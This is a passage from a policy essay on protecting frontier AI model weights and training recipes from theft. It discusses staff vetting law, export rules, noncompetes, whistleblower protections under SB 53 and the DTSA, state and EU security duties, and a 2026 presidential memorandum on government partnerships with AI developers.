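The commercial case for accepting less security is fairly strong. Suppose a company is seven months ahead of its rivals, and strict controls would slow its research by 20%, or about 2.4 months of progress a year. If theft of its weights would wipe out the whole lead, the controls would be worth the delay only if they prevented a theft that otherwise had at least a one in three chance of happening that year. If they slowed research by only 5%, a chance of about one in twelve would be enough. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest why a company might adopt two-person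 approval and a cap on outgoing data long before it moved its researchers into shielded rooms.

Those thresholds would be higher still if the stolen weights soon went out of date, or if the rival could distill the model anyway. If the experts who think nothing can stop a leading state are right, a company could pay for SL5 and still lose its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts on both sides of this argument mostly agreed that strong security was necessary against states and expensive, but disagreed about whether it was worth the cost.

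Like the earlier cost-benefit example, the company's calculation leaves out harm to outsiders. Counting that harm could make a delay of a few months worthwhile for the public even when it isn't for the company. The harm depends on what the model can do, which is a reason to match the level of security to the model. A company could run its public chatbot at SL3 and keep an unreleased model that can automate AI research at SL4 or above, since theft of the unreleased model could do more harm and it has no customers to serve.

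Companies can't put off the decision until they have built such a model, though. They can add a second approver in a week, but shielded buildings and new chips take years. Starting on those early costs money without slowing research, so it is easier to justify than imposing the full restrictions now.

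## Vetting staff, restricting them and protecting whistleblowers

A shielded data center takes years to build, but a company can start screening and watching its staff almost at once. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI has closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice presidents need approval to visit. Ma reports in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (2026) that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work by mid-November, up from 14 in all of 2025, and OpenAI 22, up from nine. But the law gives private employers much less freedom to investigate people than a government has when it protects its own secrets.

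### What an employer may check and watch

An AI company can confirm an applicant's identity, degrees and past jobs. Anthropic told investors that it expects people to keep applying under false identities, so even these checks are worth doing. If a California employer pays an outside firm to look into an applicant's background, the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act generally requires the employer to tell the applicant, get written permission and offer a copy of the report.

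Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer who now helps companies resist espionage, wants Congress to override that act. Lyons (2026) argued in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* that it effectively prevents checks for foreign influence, because no company should give a counterintelligence assessment to the person it assessed. This overstates the act's effect, since the act regulates these reports without banning them, and its rules on notice and consent do not apply when an employer already suspects misconduct. Lyons is right that a copy could show a spy what the investigators had missed, but it could also show an honest applicant that they had confused her with somebody else.

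Such mistakes matter because spies are rare. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lab and two are working for a foreign service. A check that catches one of the two and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag about 50 innocent people along with one spy. The lab could reasonably use the result to decide whom to look at more closely, but not whom to reject.

Employers have more freedom to monitor their own computers and accounts, provided they tell staff. In *TBG Insurance v. Superior Court* (2002), a California appeals court held that an employee could not expect privacy even on a company computer he kept at home, because he had signed a policy that allowed monitoring. California employers generally cannot demand passwords to personal accounts, though they can ask for relevant material when investigating misconduct. The restriction matters because Linwei Ding moved Google's files to a personal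 account. Federal law also bars most private employers from giving applicants lie detector tests.

A government security clearance involves a far deeper investigation. Applicants list their foreign contacts, debts and past addresses, and lying on the form is a crime. Investigators interview people who know the applicant and search government records, and some agencies use lie detectors. Officials resolve doubts against the applicant, and judges rarely second-guess their decisions. Only citizens normally qualify, but the government may not discriminate among them by national origin, as a nominee confirmed in written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2025).

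A lab can't do most of this, but like the government, it can investigate people more thoroughly if they could do more harm. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) proposes basic checks for most staff, a review of foreign contacts for those who test unreleased models, and the closest scrutiny for the few who could move raw weights. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 says federal agencies may help AI companies with vetting. The government could then keep sensitive findings to itself and give the company only a recommendation.

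Even the vetting for a full security clearance often fails to identify a thief. Dongfan Chung, the Boeing engineer who kept 300,000 pages of documents at home, held a clearance, as did Jinchao Wei, the sailor convicted of spying for China.

### Nationality and the export exception

A company that excluded foreigners would lose much of the talent available to it. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated, and that China was their most common place of origin. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) uses first degrees as a rough guide to origin. In its sample from a leading 2019 conference, 31% of the researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in the United States and 27% in China. VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates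 fuel US dominance in AI* reports that the Chinese share had reached 38% by 2022, slightly above the American share.

These samples cover people who publish research, and AI companies don't release comparable figures for their staff. But Metz and Tan report in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) that all 11 researchers Meta named when it announced its Superintelligence Lab in 2025 were immigrants, and seven were from China.

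Federal law generally forbids employers to hire or fire people because of their national origin. It also protects citizens, refugees and most permanent residents from discrimination based on citizenship, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires the discrimination. A lab therefore cannot decide on its own to reserve its sensitive jobs for citizens or people born in America.

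Export rules create an exception, but it is narrower than many employers think. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export, and may require a license. But permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum count as "US persons" under these rules, as citizens do. The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) warns that the export rules contain no hiring requirements and do not justify citizens-only jobs. An employer should check a worker's status only if the job involves controlled items. The department first issued this advice when it settled a case against General Motors over discrimination against non-citizens.

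The exception would have done little to stop the insiders in earlier cases. Ding had a green card, so export rules gave Google no reason to limit his access. Chung and Walter Liew were American citizens.

The government can also widen the exception suddenly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreigner, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order unprecedented, partly because the department had long held that using software remotely was not an export. Two weeks later the department sent a second letter exempting Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 rule, according to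 Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

There is a serious argument for paying attention to foreign ties. Lyons says that Chinese citizens can face prison if they refuse to help their government, and an intelligence service can threaten an employee's relatives. Just Security recommends looking at contacts and conduct, such as regular travel, business interests or continuing contact with a government's agents, rather than nationality. That would have been a good way to notice Xiaoqing Zheng, the GE engineer who ran turbine companies in China, but it could also flag every Chinese-born researcher who visits their parents. A rule that excludes one group far more than others can be unlawful unless the employer shows that the job requires it.

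Driving researchers away also harms security. Sheehan and Zhuang found that of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions six years later and ten had gone to Chinese ones. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, now one of China's leading developers. Nothing suggests that suspicion drove Yang out, but researchers who do leave because of suspicion can lawfully take years of general expertise with them.

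### Leaving for a rival

Noncompete agreements are void in California, so an engineer can leave one lab and immediately join its main competitor. Since 2024, it has also been illegal for employers there to include a noncompete in a contract or try to enforce one, even if the employee signed it in another state.

Some other states let a judge delay such a move even without a noncompete. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), the Seventh Circuit upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo manager out of a similar job at Quaker for about five months. He knew PepsiCo's plans for the coming year, and the court thought he could hardly avoid relying on them. This reasoning is called inevitable disclosure, and a California appeals court rejected it in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002).

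Employers elsewhere can pay people to wait before joining a rival. Massachusetts allows noncompetes of up to a year if the employer pays at least half the person's salary or provides something else of value that both sides agreed on. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some AI researchers on the payroll for as long as a year before they could move to a competitor. The US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most noncompetes, but a court blocked the rule in 2024 and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025.

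A delay reduces the value of the algorithmic secrets a researcher remembers. If better methods keep halving the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months, the same result would take about 40% less computing power after a six-month delay and about 65% less after a year. The methods the researcher remembered would be well out of date, although knowing which ideas had failed might stay useful for longer.

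Paid waiting periods would do little against a spy, who can pass on secrets without changing jobs. They would also slow hiring. Labs constantly hire from one another, so a lab that could delay its own researchers from joining competitors would have to wait longer for researchers from those competitors. California's rule therefore probably helps the industry as a whole, even though each company would like an exception for its own staff.

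A former employee in California still has to keep trade secrets, but it is very hard to prove that somebody used one from memory. A lab there is better off limiting what each person learns and giving staff a reason to stay, such as stock that vests over several years.

### Reports that trade secret law protects

A strict confidentiality agreement can silence an employee who has seen something dangerous as well as one who wants to sell secrets. Congress therefore included an immunity in the DTSA. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), nobody is liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets disclosed in court papers filed under seal. An employer that doesn't tell an employee about the immunity in its confidentiality agreement cannot recover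 exemplary damages or attorney's fees from that employee under the DTSA.

The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists or the public, and it does not excuse breaking into files. A whistleblower who collects evidence can also look a lot like a thief. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company's cameras recorded an employee carrying documents out of the office. He said he had given them to his lawyer to report wrongdoing, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the company's suit because the employee still had to prove that this was his only purpose.

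A contract can discourage people from speaking even where the law protects them. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company or risk losing their vested stock. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, had stock worth about $1.7 million. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologized and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested stock. The company released most former employees from the promise. That July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had also required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to report.

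California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from using such contracts to block certain reports. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that employees need only reasonable cause to believe that their disclosure reveals a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people at the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower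 Protections*.

Only staff whose job is to assess or manage serious risks have the right to report a danger that breaks no law. An engineer on another team who noticed the same danger would need to point to a violation. That may not be difficult, because SB 53 also sets safety duties. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that any employee who reports a breach of those duties is protected. The federal immunity should also apply to a suspected breach, because it covers suspected violations of state law.

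Contractors have weaker whistleblower protection than employees. A California State Assembly analysis records that lawmakers removed them from SB 53's protections, although the federal immunity still covers them. Excluding contractors to save money or trouble is a poor choice, because they may see the same files as employees and are often easier to dismiss.

### xAI's fight over training data

Companies also cite trade secrets to challenge laws that require them to disclose information. California's AB 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data that covers 12 topics. xAI sued the state in December 2025, three days before the law took effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued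 that its datasets were valuable because they were not public.

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) supports part of this argument. The Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses one after promising to keep it confidential. xAI also said the law was too vague and forced it to speak against its will.

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. The California chapter of *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic) reports that he accepted that datasets and details about them could in theory be trade secrets, but thought xAI had described its own too abstractly to show it would probably win. He saw a "distinct possibility" that the free speech claim would succeed, which was not enough for an injunction. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that xAI has appealed.

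xAI had a similar problem against OpenAI, where it also made broad claims and supplied too few facts. A summary would do it real harm if it revealed an unusual source of data or the proportions in which xAI mixes its sources. It would do little harm if it said that the model had learned from public web pages and licensed books, which competitors would assume anyway. xAI could have shown the judge under seal which of the 12 topics would expose something valuable, and asked for protection for those alone.

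### Reporting a danger without spreading a secret

People who favor tighter secrecy can point out that nobody can take back a disclosed training recipe, and that every official or lawyer who receives it becomes another target for an intelligence service. A government office might well guard the recipe less carefully than the company did. A thief who is caught could also claim to be a whistleblower.

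A company's staff may also be the only people who know that its models could harm the public or that its security is bad. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says the company reprimanded him after he sent board members a memo warning that its security against foreign spies was poor, and later fired him over an alleged leak. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. Whoever is right, a company that punished an employee for such a memo would make theft easier.

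Restricting staff conflicts less with protecting whistleblowers than it seems to, because most warnings don't need to contain the secrets that the restrictions protect. An employee can tell the attorney general that managers released a model even though it had helped testers plan a biological attack. The report doesn't need to include the weights, the training recipe or the model's answers. The employee can name the documents that prove it instead of copying them, and investigators can demand them from the company. This would also make the employee much harder to mistake for a thief.

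Monitoring needs limits so that it doesn't expose whistleblowers. The software that watches for theft may record who opened an anonymous reporting channel, so a company could have an outside firm run the channel and keep those records from its managers. Employees should also avoid writing to a lawyer from a work account. In *Holmes v. Petrovich* (2011), a California appeals court held that emails an employee had sent her lawyer from her work account were not confidential, because the company had warned staff that it might read them.

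No such arrangement helps an employee who wants to go to a newspaper after officials have ignored them. Neither SB 53 nor the federal immunity protects someone who gives trade secrets to a reporter. Withholding protection seems right for weights and training recipes, which the public does not need to judge a danger. It is harder to defend for a test result that a company has labeled secret mainly because it is embarrassing.

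## What governments require and provide

Trade secret law doesn't require a company to protect its weights, but a company that leaves them exposed may lose the right to sue over their theft. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require protection, though they leave most of the detail to developers. The US federal government has so far relied on voluntary agreements and offers of help.

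### Duties to secure weights

| Rule | Whom it binds | Duty on security | Attackers it names | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a description of how they secure unreleased weights | "Internal or external parties" | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same companies | Much the same | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
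| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Adequate protection for the model and its physical infrastructure | Insiders, outsiders not working for a state, and others the company expects | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Companies that sign | Depends largely on standards due in January 2027 | The same | None in law |

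SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a company's security. California's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its own published framework, but the developer decides what to promise in it. The developer can also weaken those promises later, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. For the smallest company covered, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

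SB 53 requires a developer to tell the state about stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury. If an intelligence service stole a copy and used it for spying, the developer would probably not have to report the theft, even if it knew about it.

Earlier bills had stricter security requirements. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required reasonable protection against "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for well-resourced attackers such as states. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 mentioned "sophisticated actors", but the state then rewrote it to follow California's law closely.

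A fixed computing threshold will also cover less over time. If training methods keep improving at their recent pace, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched in a year with about 3.5 × 10^25. That would be well below California's threshold, though still above Europe's.

The European rules are stricter, at least on paper. The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity, and the code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. A company that signs the code must define a "security goal" that specifies which attackers it intends to stop. The code lists measures such as encrypting stored weights, screening staff who could reach them and limiting how much data can leave through internal interfaces, but a signatory may use other measures that achieve the same goal. If someone takes the weights in a serious breach, the company must report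 it within five days of learning of it, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

A draft of the code would have made RAND's SL3 the minimum security level. Under the final text, a company must plan for attacks by insiders and criminals but can decide for itself whether to plan for attacks by states. It can skip the security commitment for a model weaker than one anyone can already download, which is sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

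Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused but must still comply with the act. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, enough to affect how much it spends on security.

President Trump and several AI companies announced their accord on 29 September 2026. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. According to Reuters, the White House said in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. An auditor could improve on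 California's approach by checking whether a company does what it says, but only if the standards cover weight security and the auditor is allowed to test that security.

### What the June memorandum orders

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, is mainly about getting AI into the military and intelligence agencies faster. One paragraph gives the defense and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help protect the most advanced AI, including from distillation.

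The partnerships may include:

- sharing intelligence about threats
- joint exercises in which one team attacks an AI system to find its weaknesses
- help with vetting staff
- security research that companies cannot do alone
- better physical and cyber protection for data centers
- technical support like that given to defense suppliers

The last item is fairly concrete, because the NSA already gives defense suppliers free services such as blocking connections to known malicious websites and scanning their networks for weak points. The others could be more useful to an AI company, because it cannot tell from its own logs which of its engineers a foreign service is trying to recruit.

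The memorandum does not require any developer to accept this help or meet a security standard, and it provides no money of its own. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) includes the FBI among the agencies the memorandum calls on, but the published text lists the FBI's director only as a recipient and gives the bureau no task of its own. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may contain more detail.

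The government has more power over companies that sell to it. The memorandum directs agencies to cancel contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against its policies, including the policy that AI systems used by agencies must be secure. An agency could use a contract to demand better protection for the model it buys. It would have less power over a more powerful model that the company keeps for its own research, and none over a developer that doesn't want the contract.

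The Biden White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, which NSPM-11 replaced, had also directed agencies to give developers information about foreign spying. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) nevertheless sees a change in the Trump administration, from giving technology firms a fairly free hand to a more "custodial" stance. His evidence includes an executive order of 2 June that, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, asks developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them. This sharing is also voluntary, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. If a developer handed over the weights, rather than access through an interface, it would create another copy to guard.

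### What agencies have done since

The deadline for the partnerships was 3 October 2026. Before then, several agencies set up GOLD EAGLE, a voluntary body to coordinate with the AI industry. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), a set of requests for government records, dates GOLD EAGLE's launch to 14 July and notes that it rests on no new legal authority. The agencies' September advisory on Chinese distillation also fits the memorandum's instructions, whatever errors the advisory contains.

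Small Wars Journal (2026) describes closer cooperation between the NSA and Anthropic, in which embedded AI specialists with security clearances help evaluate and harden commercial models. The article appeared three days after Trump signed the memorandum, so this arrangement cannot be a result of it.

In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Nine days after Carter's report, the Department of Justice announced the arrest over the recorder at OpenAI. Clayton said the case showed why the new force was so important, and the FBI's director called protecting American AI "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities".

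The case provides little evidence of what the force can do, because OpenAI's own surveillance specialists found the recorder while sweeping the room (Forlini, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*). The company then called the FBI and agreed with it on when to dismiss the suspect. The FBI had worked just as closely with GE in 2017, long before any memorandum on AI. Such help seems to depend mostly on a company noticing something suspicious and being willing to call the FBI.

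### Proposals to go further

*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the security of leading AI developers should be a national security responsibility rather than "a private business decision". The case is strong if a stolen model would mostly harm people outside the company. Those who accept this argument still have to choose between requiring more from companies and giving them more help.

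A mandatory standard would need to specify the kind of attacker a company must be able to stop. The regulator of American nuclear power plants already does this. It describes the attacking force that a plant's guards must defeat, and sends a mock force to test them about every three years. In the 1990s, such tests found significant weaknesses at nearly half the plants, which a review of the plants' written plans would probably have missed. The plants do not have to withstand an attack by an enemy state, because defending against one is the government's job.

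Responsibility for security would be harder to divide this way between AI companies and the government. An army can defend a power plant from outside, but only an AI company can redesign the servers that a foreign hacker attacks. A fair rule might require developers to stop criminals and ordinary insiders at their own expense, with the government sharing the cost of defenses against foreign states.

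Testing by skilled attackers is easier to introduce than a full standard. European Union rules already require important financial firms to let testers imitate real attackers on their live systems at least every three years. A government team could test an AI company the same way, using methods that private testers don't know. The company would learn more from failing such a test than from a compliance report, but leaked findings would give thieves a guide to breaking in.

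The government could also give clearances to a few security staff at each developer so that it could warn them about specific threats. It already does this for some companies that run critical infrastructure, even if they hold no classified contracts. The developers' researchers would not need clearances, and the weights would not become classified.

Congress took a small step toward mandatory rules in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which requires the Pentagon to develop physical and cyber security requirements for companies that supply it with advanced AI. Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, wants lawmakers to put the main parts of NSPM-11 into law as well. He argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that this would turn a policy stance into a credible commitment. Without such a law, a later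 president could cancel the memorandum as easily as Trump canceled Biden's.

### How defense contractors protect classified information

Companies that hold classified information follow much stricter rules than any AI law imposes. A contractor needs clearances for its facility, its senior managers and everyone who handles the material. It must limit foreign owners' influence, report suspicious contacts and run a program to detect disloyal staff. Government inspectors visit, and a contractor that fails badly can lose its clearance and therefore its work.

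These rules would not automatically apply to a frontier model. Under the executive order on classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or had someone produce for it. A developer's own weights don't qualify, although a version built for an intelligence agency might. Congress made an exception for nuclear weapons data, which can be secret no matter who produces it. It would probably have to pass a similar law before officials could classify private weights.

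The federal office that oversees classification estimated contractors' security costs at somewhat over $1 billion a year in the mid-2010s. That is about $100,000 for each of roughly 12,000 facilities, although large contractors spend far more. An AI company could easily afford the average. Delay would be a bigger problem, since a top secret clearance was taking about eight months in early 2025. The methods a new researcher was hired to improve might be well out of date before the researcher could start.

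It is hard to say how well the rules work, because nobody can count the thefts they prevented, but they have failed against some insiders. Harold Martin, a cleared contractor who worked at the NSA, took home about 50 terabytes of data over roughly two decades before the FBI arrested him in 2016. That is enough for about 50 copies of a one-terabyte model. Martin had been cleared as trustworthy, but someone also needed to check what he carried out of the building.

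Hackers have often avoided classified networks and gone after less protected ones. In 2018 the *Washington Post* reported that Chinese government hackers had taken 614 gigabytes of data on undersea warfare from a Navy contractor. The material was highly sensitive, but the contractor kept it on an unclassified network. An AI company that secured its weights could still lose its training recipes this way, because researchers discuss them on ordinary office systems.

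A developer that writes its own security framework under SB 53 and assesses its own compliance has at least as much room to fall short as defense contractors had under the Pentagon's rules for sensitive but unclassified data. For years, those contractors could vouch for their own compliance with 110 requirements, and inspectors found that many had not met them. In November 2025 the Pentagon began phasing in outside assessments, which it expected to cost a small firm about $100,000 each.

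### Objections to a larger government role

The most serious objection is that officials could use security as a reason to control what companies build and whom they serve. In June 2026, an export order led Anthropic to shut off two models for everyone. Protect Democracy reports that OpenAI agreed to limit distribution of its forthcoming models after informal negotiation, without a public order. Earlier, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred using its model for lethal autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that NSPM-11 does not settle who decides such limits.

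A company that relied on the same government to vet its staff, test its defenses and buy its products would find it harder to refuse its demands. Congress could reduce that risk by giving the security checks to an agency that doesn't buy AI, publishing the standard and letting companies appeal to a judge. If officials use private pressure to get what they want under a voluntary arrangement, a company may have no order to challenge in court.

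Tighter security also concentrates power inside companies. If only a few managers and officials can see what the strongest model does, fewer people can object when someone misuses it. Expensive requirements would favor the richest developers unless the government helped smaller ones pay. These problems don't justify guarding weights poorly, but they are reasons to let independent inspectors and whistleblowers see how a company uses its secret models.

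The loss of foreign talent depends on how many jobs require a security clearance. Requiring one for every researcher would exclude most noncitizens. Requiring one only for the roughly 20 people RAND would allow to copy the weights would leave nearly all research jobs open to foreigners, but it would still shut some trusted engineers out of important work.

Officials can limit how much the rules delay research by reserving the strictest ones for models whose theft would be most dangerous. They would have to judge the danger before a model's release, and developers who want to avoid those rules would have an incentive to understate what their models can do. Early government testing would help, provided the testers don't rely on the developer's own results.
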